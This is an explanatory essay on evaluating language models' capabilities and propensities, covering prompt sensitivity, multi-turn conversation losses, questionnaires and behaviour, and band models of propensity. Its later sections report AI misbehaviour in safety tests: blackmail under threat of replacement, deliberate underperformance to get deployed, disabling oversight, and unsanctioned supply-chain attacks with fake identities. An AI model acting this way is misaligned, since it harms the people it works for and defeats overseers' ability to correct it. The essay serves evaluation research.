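In the dispositional account's formula, p(v | π, θ), training determines θ, and the prompt is part of π. Voudouris and colleagues divide π into task demands and incentives, but they also allow for other features, such as how ambiguous a prompt is. They need these other features because adding a blank line before a question can change a model's answer, even though it makes the question no harder for a person and gives nobody a reason to answer differently.

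### Telling context from chance

A model can also give different answers to the same input, because the sampling software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token.

Suppose a tester asks two models the same question in two wordings. One model is erratic and answers correctly half the time with either wording. The other is wording-dependent, always right with one wording and always wrong with the other. If the tester runs each wording once, the wording-dependent model gives one right answer and one wrong one, but so does the erratic model half the time. Running each wording 20 times tells them apart, because the erratic model gets about 10 right with each wording, while the wording-dependent model gets all 20 right with one and none with the other.

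Statisticians describe the difference with the law of total variance:

total variance = variance between the wordings' success rates + average variance within a wording.

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, both models have a total variance of 0.25. The erratic model's variance is entirely between answers to the same wording, while the wording-dependent model's is entirely between different wordings. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the same law of total variance to separate differences between questions from sampling noise.

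More runs with one wording give a more precise success rate for that wording, but they don't show how the model would do with another. To reduce the error due to wording, a tester has to average over several wordings. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adds that averaging within a single test design doesn't reduce the effect of choices such as temperature or scoring method, and recommends reporting how much the result depends on them.

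How much the prompt and repeated sampling each contribute to variation in a model's answers depends on what the tester measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) sampled answers to creative tasks repeatedly. The prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in originality and repeated sampling for 11%. For fluency, which in creativity research usually means the number of ideas, the prompt accounted for 4% and repeated sampling for 34%. Someone who compared two prompts by running each once could easily mistake noise in fluency for an effect of the prompt.

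A model that gives the same answer every time to one prompt can still give a different answer when the prompt is reworded. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models had to pick and rank 20 genes from the same experimental data. For some models, two prompts with nearly the same meaning produced lists that hardly overlapped, even when repeated runs of each prompt gave almost the same list.

### Typos, padding and paraphrase

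Early chat models could be highly sensitive to wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 result in which Llama-2-70B-chat's score differed by 45 percentage points between the best and worst prompts.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this is still true of recent models by altering the questions in popular benchmarks without changing the right answers. The alterations included typos, stray characters around the prompt, added material such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and paraphrases. A language model checked a sample of the altered questions, and people checked the kinds most likely to have lost information. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the altered question still contained everything needed to answer it.

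The table gives the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each figure compares the original prompt with the *worst* version in its group.

| Change to the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and spacing errors | 9.4 | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Stray characters around it | 21.6 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added personas, phrases and the like | 14.8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
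| Paraphrase | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.7 |

Stray characters badly affected the small Llama model and hardly affected the two commercial ones, but typos lowered all three scores. Because the figures are for the worst version, a typical typo does less harm than they suggest. Romanou and colleagues also ran each version only once, and the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be low partly by chance. They estimate that such changes account for up to half of the variance in a model's results, but say this is an upper limit because it includes random variation between runs.

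Changing the prompt does not always change a model's performance much. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on 1,037 questions from the American law-school entrance exam with no system prompt, with an expert persona and with a constrained answer format. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, scores were equivalent to within two percentage points in every comparison between prompts.

The two results are compatible because the LSAT study changed only the instructions around the questions, whereas typos damage the questions themselves. The leading models in the LSAT study also scored 97 to 99%, which left little room for a prompt to help, and GPT-5 did almost no reasoning in the typo experiment. For strong models that reason before they answer, ordinary changes to the instructions probably matter little when a question has one right answer. The gene example shows that wording can matter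 a great deal when a question has no single right answer, since many different lists of 20 genes could be defensible.

### Conversations that go wrong

Most benchmarks put the whole task in one message, but people often explain what they want bit by bit. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one example, the simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user adds that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes.

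Fifteen models did worse on every task when the information was split across several messages, by 39% on average. When all the pieces were listed in a single message, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so rewriting the tasks as pieces accounted for little of the drop.

Laban and Hayashi ran each instruction ten times in each format, which let them separate a model's best results from its consistency. The 90th percentile of the scores, their measure of best results, fell by 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. So the models could usually still do the tasks, but they succeeded much less consistently from one run to the next.

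In a conversation, chance can turn into context. If a model happens to guess in its first reply that no snowballs melt, that guess is part of the input for every later reply. Lowering the temperature therefore helps less than it does with a single message. At temperature zero, the gap between GPT-4o's good and bad runs was about 3 points when it got the whole instruction at once. It was about 30 points when the instruction came in pieces, even with the simulated user at temperature zero too. (In practice, large models aren't perfectly repeatable even at that setting.)

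These models date from early 2025 or before. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team later tested newer models and found that the average loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, with some models losing only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same method on five models. Splitting the instructions lowered scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, by 14 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16 for Grok 4.5 and 22 for Qwen3-14B, the smallest model. Grok 4.5 had the highest score with complete instructions but not the smallest loss, so a model's rank on single messages doesn't determine its rank in conversation.

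They also tested whether a model's own earlier replies lower its score. They replayed each conversation with the same user messages, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last reply again. The average score rose by 2.7 points, roughly a seventh of the average loss. Repeating "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply gave practically the same improvement, so the improvement didn't come from shortening the conversation.

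The small average hides large effects in both directions. Removing the earlier replies raised scores by 22 points on tasks that involved calling software functions but lowered them by 13 points on coding, perhaps because the earlier replies contained useful code. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, it turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures. Some of these outcomes would have changed anyway on a second run. The researchers also replaced single replies and repeated 60 of the most influential replacements. Only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs, even though the temperature was zero.

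Researchers disagree about whether the loss reflects a lack of capability. Liu, Zhu and colleagues argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) that the models are capable enough and that the loss comes from a gap between what users mean and what models infer. The small fall in the models' best results supports this view, and so does *Found in Conversation* (2026), in which further training raised a small Llama model's accuracy on split instructions from 45% to 72%. But unclear intentions can't be the whole explanation. When Laban and Hayashi added a final message that restated everything, GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks rose from 59% to 77%, still well short of the 93% it reached when given only the complete instruction. It had all the information by then, so something in the earlier conversation was still lowering its score.

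Some long conversations do less harm than this. In *MIRAGE* (2026), which tests how assistants use evidence from earlier in a conversation, GPT-5 was nearly stable as the conversation changed, while Claude 4.5 Haiku and several open models got worse. *ToolTurns* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on a second follow-up. It warns that its scoring may penalize follow-ups unfairly, because the judge doesn't get the evidence the model collected for earlier requests.

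### Roles, languages and settings

Telling a model to be an expert didn't change its LSAT score, but instructions about manner can change how it behaves considerably. For example, the system prompts that Anthropic used to find persona vectors made small models either more or less sycophantic. This is roughly what we would expect, because a role makes some kinds of text more probable, which directly affects tone and attitude. It can't supply knowledge that the weights lack, and it adds little when the model already gives nearly the best answer it can.

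*AI Behavioral Science* (2025) lists the input's language, wording and framing among the things that can significantly change a model's output. Different people wrote the training text in each language, and some languages have far more of it than others, so we would expect a model's knowledge and attitudes to vary by language. The effect is hard to measure because a translated question may be harder than the original. A tester could translate the questions back into English and test the model on those too, just as Laban and Hayashi put their pieces back into one message. If the model does well on the retranslated questions, the translation probably didn't lose anything important.

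The setting also includes the software around the model, and differences in that software explain why GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3. Some parts of a setting, such as incentives, pressure from users and signs that the model is being tested, raise separate questions.

### Questionnaires and conduct

Researchers often give language models personality questionnaires written for people. This is an easy way to predict behaviour, as long as the answers match what the model does elsewhere.

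Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, compared 25 models' questionnaire answers with their responses to dilemmas. They rewrote questionnaire statements as statements about giving advice, then turned those into 2,262 dilemmas, each with two possible courses of action. In one, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings. Three people had to agree that each dilemma was a fair test of its statement. For the comparison with questionnaires, the researchers used only dilemmas where people disagreed about what to do, so that a model couldn't just follow an obvious social norm.

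All the models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. Their self-ratings also often failed to predict which models would give more impulsive advice. The researchers told the models to commit to one option, so the results don't show how often a model would avoid choosing if allowed to.

A mismatch might also arise because the behavioural test is flawed. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) points out that such tests often use items that nobody has independently shown to be connected to the trait. It also lists studies that found questionnaires reliable for models, but a reliable questionnaire can still fail to predict behaviour.

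In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked when questionnaires predict a model's behaviour. They gave 11 models two kinds of questionnaire. One measures the Big Five, broad traits such as conscientiousness and extraversion. The other asks about a specific behaviour, such as whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in a certain card game. The models then did four behavioural tasks, either in the same conversation or in a new one.

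The Big Five did not predict the model's behaviour in either case, but the specific questionnaire did better, as the table shows. A correlation of 1 means that two things vary together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The last column compares a model's behaviour in the two kinds of conversation.

| Behaviour | Answers and conduct, same conversation | Answers and conduct, separate conversations | Conduct in one and in the other |
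|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, the correlation vanished when the questionnaire was no longer in the model's input. The models described themselves fairly consistently in both cases, but their behaviour changed. The questionnaire had therefore worked as a prompt rather than revealing an existing tendency. Implicit bias hardly changed between conversations, but the more strongly a model stated an intention to avoid stereotypes, the more stereotyped its associations were.

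The models differed in ways the averages don't show. Only two of the 11, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive overall correlation in separate conversations.

Kocielnik and colleagues then assigned the models 30 different personas to see whether a definite character would make behaviour more consistent. The models' self-descriptions mostly became more consistent between conversations, but their conduct did not. None of the nine other models gained a clearly positive correlation between self-descriptions and conduct.

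### Traits or profiles?

Psychologists had a similar argument about people. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel argued that broad traits such as honesty or aggressiveness are poor predictors of what a person will do in a particular situation. Kocielnik and colleagues put the usual correlation between a broad trait and a specific behaviour at no more than about 0.2, which means the trait accounts for at most about 4% of the variation in the behaviour.

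Defenders of traits, such as Seymour Epstein, replied that single acts are noisy and that averages over many acts are much more predictable. If any two acts correlate at only 0.2, the averages of two separate sets of 25 acts correlate at 25 × 0.2 / (1 + 24 × 0.2), or about 0.86. This defence doesn't apply to the questionnaires that Taubenfeld and colleagues gave to models, because the researchers had already averaged each model's advice over many dilemmas.

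In 1995, Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed that the stable part of a personality is a profile of the form "if this situation, then that behaviour". Two children might be equally aggressive on average, but one lashes out when other children tease him and takes criticism from adults calmly, while the other does the reverse. If each child keeps to his pattern all summer, both have stable personalities, though neither behaves the same way everywhere. A single score for aggressiveness would not distinguish them, just as a benchmark average does not distinguish systems A and B.

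An if-then profile is close to what the dispositional account calls a response curve, except that the situations differ in kind rather than in difficulty. On this view, if a model flatters users in one context and corrects them in another, the two findings are two points on the curve and don't show that the model lacks dispositions.

There is some evidence for such profiles in language models. When Taubenfeld and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each dilemma, more than 90% on average recommended the same action, even for dilemmas that divided people almost evenly. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* found that measured propensities and capabilities together predicted performance better than capabilities alone, which would be hard to explain if the propensities were just noise.

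Sceptics doubt that current models have stable values or traits to measure. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that what people call dispositions in these models are links between how a model describes itself and how it behaves, and that these links may not hold from one context to another. Participants in a workshop that Stanford HAI reported on debated whether anyone could measure latent traits in AI at all, and they had almost no consensus even on what "reasoning" means for AI.

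The sycophancy results support the sceptics' view of broad traits. But implicit bias was almost perfectly consistent in the same study, which counts against a general claim that nothing about a model's conduct lasts. Some tendencies seem to be more stable than others.

A better argument for the sceptics than inconsistent behaviour is that every system has a profile if the "if" part can be as specific as we like. Even a system that reacts to each exact string of words in its own arbitrary way would have one. The models that chose genes had profiles in this sense, since they chose one set of genes for the first prompt and another for the second. A profile is useful only if a tester can recognize its kinds of situation in new wording. Twenty samples of the same dilemma can't show this, because the text never changes. A tester would have to write each situation in several ways, estimate the profile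 from half of the versions and see whether it predicts the model's behaviour in the other half.

### Which changes should matter

Some changes in context should change a model's behaviour. If a user mentions a nut allergy, a tester should count an unchanged recipe as a failure. Other changes should make no difference, such as a typo or an extra space in an arithmetic problem. Romanou and colleagues' workable rule for exams is that a change shouldn't matter if it leaves the right answer the same and removes nothing needed to find it. The rule doesn't cover requests that have no right answer.

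A persona shouldn't change a model's answer to a sum, but it may reasonably change how much risk the model takes in a card game. Evaluators who disagree about personas can therefore both be right. Romanou and colleagues include an added persona among the changes that should not affect a model's answers, so a model that ignores it does well on their test. Kocielnik and colleagues worry that a company might give a model a cautious persona and get cautious self-descriptions without more cautious behaviour. A single overall figure for sensitivity to personas would combine acceptable changes, like those in the card game, with unwanted ones, like a different answer to the sum.

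People disagree even about the value of random variation. If people are evenly divided over a dilemma and a model gives the same advice nearly every time, a user who asks twice will probably appreciate the consistency, but the model may be pushing millions of people in the same direction. When Taubenfeld and colleagues took one answer from each of ten different models, the models still agreed at least 83% of the time on average, so a user who switched to another assistant would seldom get different advice. They leave open whether a model should vary its advice in such cases.

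## How propensities vary with incentives

Voudouris and colleagues define a propensity by how behaviour varies with incentives. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to get into a locked car, then explain it once the user adds that a child is trapped inside. Here the incentive is the added detail about the child. Their examples of incentives include whether the prompt presents the behaviour as justified, whether the user seems malicious or vulnerable, whether a refusal would disappoint the user, and whether anyone appears to be monitoring the exchange. A tester measures a propensity in the same way as a capability, but varies incentives instead of task demands.

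### An example about honesty

Voudouris and colleagues illustrate the method with a model's propensity to give honest answers under pressure, though they report no measurements. The tester would vary how strongly the user justifies a request, how urgent the user's need seems, and whether there are signs of oversight. Three levels of justification, three of urgency, and signs of oversight either present or absent would give 18 combinations to test.

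But the proposed test counts whether a model gives disallowed practical advice, which is not the same as dishonesty. A model that gives accurate instructions for forging a passport has broken a rule without saying anything false. If it instead pretended not to know how, it would be dishonest, but the test would count this as good behaviour.

An honesty test would instead have to count, for example, whether a model contradicts an answer it gives when there is no pressure. Suppose a model says that ethanol boils at 78 °C when a tester simply asks. The tester then asks again in a new conversation, after a user has explained that their job depends on the figure being 87 °C. If the model now says 87 °C, the pressure has changed its answer. The tester would still have to distinguish a dishonest answer from a revised estimate, since the user's message is also weak evidence about ethanol.

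Incentives are also harder to measure than task demands, since urgency has no natural unit comparable to the number of steps in a sum. Calling a justification strong because it changed the model's behavior is circular, as is calling a problem hard because the model failed it. People could rate the justifications beforehand, but what seems persuasive to them may not be what changes a model's output.

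### Too much and too little

Voudouris and colleagues expect the curve for many propensities to have a different shape from the curve for a capability, because a model can be too honest for some tasks as well as too dishonest. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues turn this idea into a mathematical model. (José Hernández-Orallo is an author of this paper too.)

In one of the researchers' examples, a system chooses between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. These options are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, and the researchers count the 50% chance of $30 as correct because it has the highest average. A very cautious system takes the certain $10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance, so both answer incorrectly. On a scale where negative numbers mean seeking risk and positive numbers mean avoiding it, the researchers give this question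 a band from −3 to 1. A system whose propensity lies within that band will probably answer correctly.

No curve that only rises can represent this. The standard capability model is the Rasch model with an added slope a. It gives a success probability of L(a(θ − b)), where L(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), so more ability θ never hurts. The band model multiplies two such curves, one rising and one falling:

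p = K × L(s(θ − b₁)) × L(s(b₂ − θ)).

Here θ is the system's position on the propensity scale, and b₁ and b₂ are the lower and upper limits of the band. The first L is small if the system has too little of the propensity, and the second is small if it has too much. As the upper limit rises towards infinity, the second L approaches 1 and the formula becomes the capability model again, so on this view a system can't have too much of a capability.

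The slope s and the factor K depend on r, which is half the width of the band:

s = a + exp(1/r) − 1 and K = 1 / L(s × r)².

K and the adjusted slope correct two faults that appear when the two curves are simply multiplied. First, the probability would never reach 1, even at the middle of the band, and its peak would be lower for narrower bands. Suppose a system has to pick the pot with more money. If a red pot holds $100 and a blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. The first choice has a narrower band, but a system that prefers blue should always get both right. K therefore raises the peak to 1. Second, the probability at the limits of a narrow band would be well below 50%. The adjusted slope keeps it between 50% and 57% when a is 1.

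For the $10 question, r is 2. With a = 1, s is about 1.65 and K is about 1.08. A system with a propensity of 0 has a success probability of 1.08 × L(4.95) × L(1.65), or about 90%.

The researchers gave a language model, GPT-4.1, a description of each level of the propensity from −3 to 3 and used it to estimate the band for each question. Working down from 0 one level at a time, the model estimated whether a system at that level would choose the unbiased option more than half the time. The last level to pass is the lower limit of the band. Repeating the procedure upwards from 0 gives the upper limit.

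Once the bands are known, a tester can estimate a system's propensity by finding the value of θ that makes its answers most probable. In another of the paper's questions, a researcher can choose a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400 or a 75.2% chance of $515. The band for this question runs from −1 to 3. Suppose a system gets the $10 question right and this one wrong.

| Propensity | $10 question right | Funding question right | First right, second wrong |
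|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 17% | 1% | 17% |
| −2 | 90% | 17% | 74% |
| −1 | 100% | 54% | 46% |
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 9% |
| 2 | 17% | 90% | 2% |

The best estimate is about −2, which means the system is fairly risk-seeking. Two answers are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they show how questions with different bands help locate a system on the scale.

The table also shows a weakness in the formula. A system at 0 has no bias towards or against risk, so it should always choose the option with the highest average. Yet the formula gives it a 90% chance of being right on the $10 question and gives a slightly reckless system at −1 a 100% chance, only because −1 is the middle of the band. A curve with a flat top would fit the idea better. Similarly, an extremely cautious system would take the guaranteed $500 and be right, but the formula gives a system at 3 only a 54% chance because the band stops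 there.

### Red cars, quiet evenings and overconfident economists

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and giving answers beyond one's knowledge, which they call ultracrepidarianism. For each, they wrote about 350 multiple-choice questions, easy enough that a wrong answer would reflect bias rather than a lack of ability. In one, the model must pick the best of a red, a blue and a yellow car, and the yellow car is the most fuel-efficient. In another, a journalist asks an economist how an experimental medical technology will affect financial markets, and the unbiased answer is to admit a lack of expertise.

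Twelve models answered the questions without a system prompt and with each of seven system prompts, which told them to have preferences ranging from absolute in one direction to absolute in the other. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, the measured propensity correlated with the instructed one at 0.9 or higher. Only four of the 12 models reached that level for seeking company. GPT-4o's low correlation for seeking company comes largely from one estimate with a standard error of 1.96. Its measured propensity rose with the instructed one across the other six levels, although the paper concludes that it resisted the prompts to seek or avoid company.

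These experiments show that the method can detect a bias the researchers introduced. They don't measure how a propensity varies with incentives in the sense Voudouris and colleagues intend, because a system prompt that orders a model to avoid risk is an instruction rather than an incentive. Each estimate also describes the model and prompt together, so it is hard to pick one as the risk aversion of Llama 3.2. Without a system prompt, the model was strongly risk-seeking, at −2.79. When a prompt told it to have no preference about risk, its estimate was 1.33, although the curve fitted those answers poorly.

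The researchers then asked whether propensities help predict which questions a model gets right. They used 360 questions, each with a text. Half the texts did not contain the answer, so a model inclined to overreach would invent one. They rated each question on the 18 demand scales of Zhou and colleagues, added the propensity bands, and trained a predictor for each model with and without the bands. Random guessing scores 0.5, as in the earlier work on those scales.

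| Instructed tendency to overreach | Demands only | With the overreaching band | With all four bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong caution (−2) | 0.686 | 0.703 | 0.689 |
| Neutral (0) | 0.673 | 0.689 | 0.693 |
| Strong overreaching (+2) | 0.670 | 0.689 | 0.689 |

The average improvement was between 0.003 and 0.020, and the bands made predictions worse for some models. On six existing benchmarks unrelated to these propensities, the bands made no significant difference when the predictor had trained on questions from the same benchmarks. When the predictor was tested on a benchmark left out of its training, the bands raised the score by 0.019, with gains for 10 of the 12 models.

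The gain is small but fairly consistent. It is indirect evidence for propensities, because the predictor received the questions' bands, not the models' measured propensities. The result shows that the bands contain information about which questions a model will get right. A more demanding test would measure a model's propensity on one set of questions and use that number in the formula to predict its answers on another.

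### Are capability and propensity independent?

The band model distinguishes capability from propensity by the shape of a curve, while Voudouris and colleagues distinguish them by which features of the context matter. These criteria can conflict. For example, a propensity to leak passwords is never useful to a model whose task is to protect them, so the model's success would keep rising as the propensity fell.

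Voudouris and colleagues call capabilities and propensities conceptually independent. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, describe a propensity as a tendency to attempt an act and a capability as the ability to perform it. Either can exist without the other. One system might try to prevent a shutdown without knowing which commands would work, while another might be able to prevent it on request but never do so otherwise.

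A test may not measure a model's capabilities separately from its propensities. A refusal counts as a failure in most capability tests, which is why Harding and Sharadin separate how often a model tries from how well it does when it tries. Incentives can also reduce success without causing refusals. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics. In one condition, they also told the model that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. The model did worse in that condition, and its written reasoning mentioned the need to underperform.

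The questions were no harder in that condition, so the chance of a correct answer depends on an incentive as well as on task demands. By the definitions of Voudouris and colleagues, the same behaviour therefore shows a capability when a tester varies the difficulty and a propensity when a tester varies the consequences. It seems better to think of capability and propensity as directions on a single response surface. A tester who wants a capability curve has to hold the incentives fixed and should report what they were.

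The shape of the curve can sometimes reveal that incentives have interfered. Suppose a model solves 98% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones, and that some incentive makes it give a wrong answer on purpose to 30% of the problems it could solve. Its success rates fall to 69% and 35%. Difficulty can't explain why a model fails three in ten trivial problems, so the tester has a reason to look for another cause. (A model that deliberately failed only the hard problems would leave no such clue.)

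A single cue can also affect both how hard a task is and how inclined the model is to do it. Suppose a user justifies a request for a chemical procedure by saying they are a chemist, and describes the steps they have already completed. The justification may make the model more inclined to help, while the details make helping easier. A tester can separate the effects by writing four versions of the request, with the justification alone, the details alone, both, and neither. Urgency can also affect both difficulty and inclination if the user asks for a one-line reply, because the model then has less room to work out the answer.

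Some incentives affect only systems that can detect them. For example, a model that cannot follow a long email thread will not respond to a threat that appears late in the thread. A low rate of misbehaviour may therefore reflect poor reading comprehension, and the rate could rise in a more capable model even if that model is no more inclined to misbehave.

### Blackmail under two kinds of pressure

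Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) varied two incentives that might lead a model to act against the company using it: a conflict between the model's goal and the company's, and a threat to replace the model. In passages reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic reports that models from every major provider it tested showed some willingness to do harm, including blackmail and corporate espionage, when they had enough autonomy and met obstacles to their goals. Summerfield and colleagues describe a fictional scenario in which a model blackmailed an employee after finding an email that revealed the employee's affair.

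Varying the two pressures separately tells a tester much more than a rate from one scenario. Here are invented blackmail rates for two models:

| Condition | Reactive model | Steady model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither pressure | 0% | 38% |
| Goal conflict only | 5% | 39% |
| Threat of replacement only | 10% | 40% |
| Both pressures | 40% | 40% |

A company could use the reactive model fairly safely by avoiding situations like the last condition, while the steady model would blackmail people in ordinary situations. A tester who ran only the last condition would miss this difference and conclude that the models are equally prone to blackmail.

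The steady model is a problem for the definition of a propensity. Its behaviour hardly varies with incentives, so if a propensity has to vary with them, this model barely has a propensity to blackmail, even though its tendency is the more worrying one. Defenders of the definition could reply that the rate would fall under stronger incentives not to blackmail. A simpler reply is that a propensity consists in how likely the behaviour is at each level of incentive, whether or not that likelihood changes.

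Four conditions are also too few to show how the effect of a replacement threat grows with its strength, though they can show that the threat matters. A tester could vary how certain the replacement is, or whether it will happen in an hour or in a year. Anthropic notes that its blackmail scenarios let models try to prevent an imminent action, and that it had not explored misbehaviour aimed at a more distant threat.

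### Unrequested attacks in a simulation

In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests AI models, reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack inserts malicious code into software that other people rely on. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts disputing accurate security reviews. The Institute had switched off the classifiers that normally block this kind of activity.

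These rates reflect both inclination and skill, because they count only completed attacks. Suppose Sol had attempted attacks in 40% of runs and completed 16% of those attempts, while Astra had attempted attacks in 35% of runs and completed 83%. The rates of completed attacks would be almost exactly as reported, even though Sol was more inclined to attack. This is probably not what happened, since the Institute also found that Astra carried out a range of unsanctioned activities at a higher rate than the other two models. But to compare the models' propensities to attack, a tester would need the rates of attempted attacks.

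The tests give some indication of how Astra's behaviour varies with context. When the Institute rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which the other models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

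That reply is part of the context, so the 29.2% figure partly depends on what the Institute's software answered. It would be useful to know what Astra does after a clear "no", after a "yes" and after silence. If a refusal nearly always stopped it, a company could prevent many attacks by making sure someone answers. The Institute itself says the main limitation is that the model may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation.

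Other tests rank the same two models in the opposite order. OpenAI reports that in realistic browsing and workplace settings, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take harmful actions such as making unauthorized transactions or getting around controls. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, one set of 54,218 simulated tasks produced 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. OpenAI ran these tests on its own models, so the results deserve some caution, but they don't contradict the Institute's results, because the tests differ in the tasks, the temptations and the behaviour counted. Astra may behave better than Sol in an office and worse in a security exercise, just as Mischel and Shoda's two children were aggressive in different situations.

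Even one institute's figures for one model depend on what it counts. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports the Institute's earlier finding that Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of its cybersecurity tests. Cheating meant taking any out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve the task's goal. That rate is twice Sol's rate of completed supply-chain attacks, but the model need not have changed between the two measurements.

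### Nim's orange and the single alarming case

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute think that research on AI "scheming" (covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend) has repeated the mistakes of research on ape language. In the 1970s, researchers reported that chimpanzees and gorillas could form sentences in sign language. The psychologist Herb Terrace then documented every interaction between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange. A simpler hypothesis could explain it, which was that Nim had learned to keep signing until food arrived.

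In their view, much of the evidence for scheming is similarly anecdotal, lacks adequate controls and isn't based on a clear theory of what would count as scheming. They discuss an experiment in which the prompt told a model that it must achieve its goal at all costs and that nothing else mattered. When the model found that its developers had a different goal, it sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism. A simpler explanation than scheming is that the model followed an emphatic instruction. Removing the emphasis or adding an equally emphatic instruction to respect oversight would help test this, and each change would add a point to the response curve.

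The critique also applies to descriptions of motives. Anthropic wrote that the harmful behaviours in its study came from deliberate strategic reasoning, not confusion. Researchers usually infer this from the reasoning a model writes out, but Summerfield and colleagues point out that it's disputed whether such text reflects how the model arrives at its actions. A response curve doesn't show what a model's motives are, or whether it has any. But if blackmail becomes more common whenever a tester adds a threat of replacement, people can act on that finding without answering those questions.

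Voudouris and colleagues make a related complaint about red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Testers can't tell from a few prompts chosen to cause a failure whether the behaviour needs a contrived provocation or would also occur in ordinary use. The September tests are less open to this objection than an anecdote, because they compare the rates of three models and include a change to the instructions, but they still cover only a small part of the range of conditions.

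However, a single case is sometimes enough to justify action. The UK AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models and later discovered that in 10 of the runs, an AI agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions the Institute catalogued. The Institute declared a security incident and contained it within about an hour of the discovery. The overall rate of 8% is an average across the models and isn't accurate for any one of them, but an accurate rate wasn't needed to see that the tests had to stop.

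One case can prove that a system is able to do something harmful and that at least one realistic situation leads to it. How much a low rate matters depends on how often the situation arises and how bad the result is. At Astra's rate of 34 serious flags in 54,218 simulated tasks, a company that ran a million similar tasks a day would get about 630 flags. To reduce that number, the company would have to vary the features of the tasks to find out which ones lead to the flagged actions.

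## When a test hides, changes or imitates what it is meant to reveal

A model may fail a test despite having the capability, pass without having it, or behave differently because it is being tested. Philosophers have described similar problems with the dispositions of objects such as glasses and wires. A mask stops a disposition from showing, a fink gives or removes the disposition when its stimulus occurs, and a mimic produces the typical behaviour in something that lacks the disposition. Harding and Sharadin already describe filters as masks, but AI testers have no settled use for "fink" or "mimic". Applying all three terms to AI tests is therefore an analogy, and it fits some cases badly.

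### Masks

A mask does not have to block a disposition completely. Turyn argues in *On dispositional masks* that if bubble wrap lowers a glass's chance of breaking from 10% to 1%, it masks the glass's fragility even when the glass does break. A mask may also only weaken the effect, so that a wrapped glass chips where an unwrapped one would shatter.

Turyn's test for a mask compares two sets of cases, with the suspected mask present in every case in one set. If the behaviour is less likely in that set, the suspected factor is a mask. The test distinguishes masking from chance. When a fair coin lands on heads, nothing has masked its disposition to land on tails. Likewise, if a model solves a problem nine times in ten, its one failure needs no special explanation.

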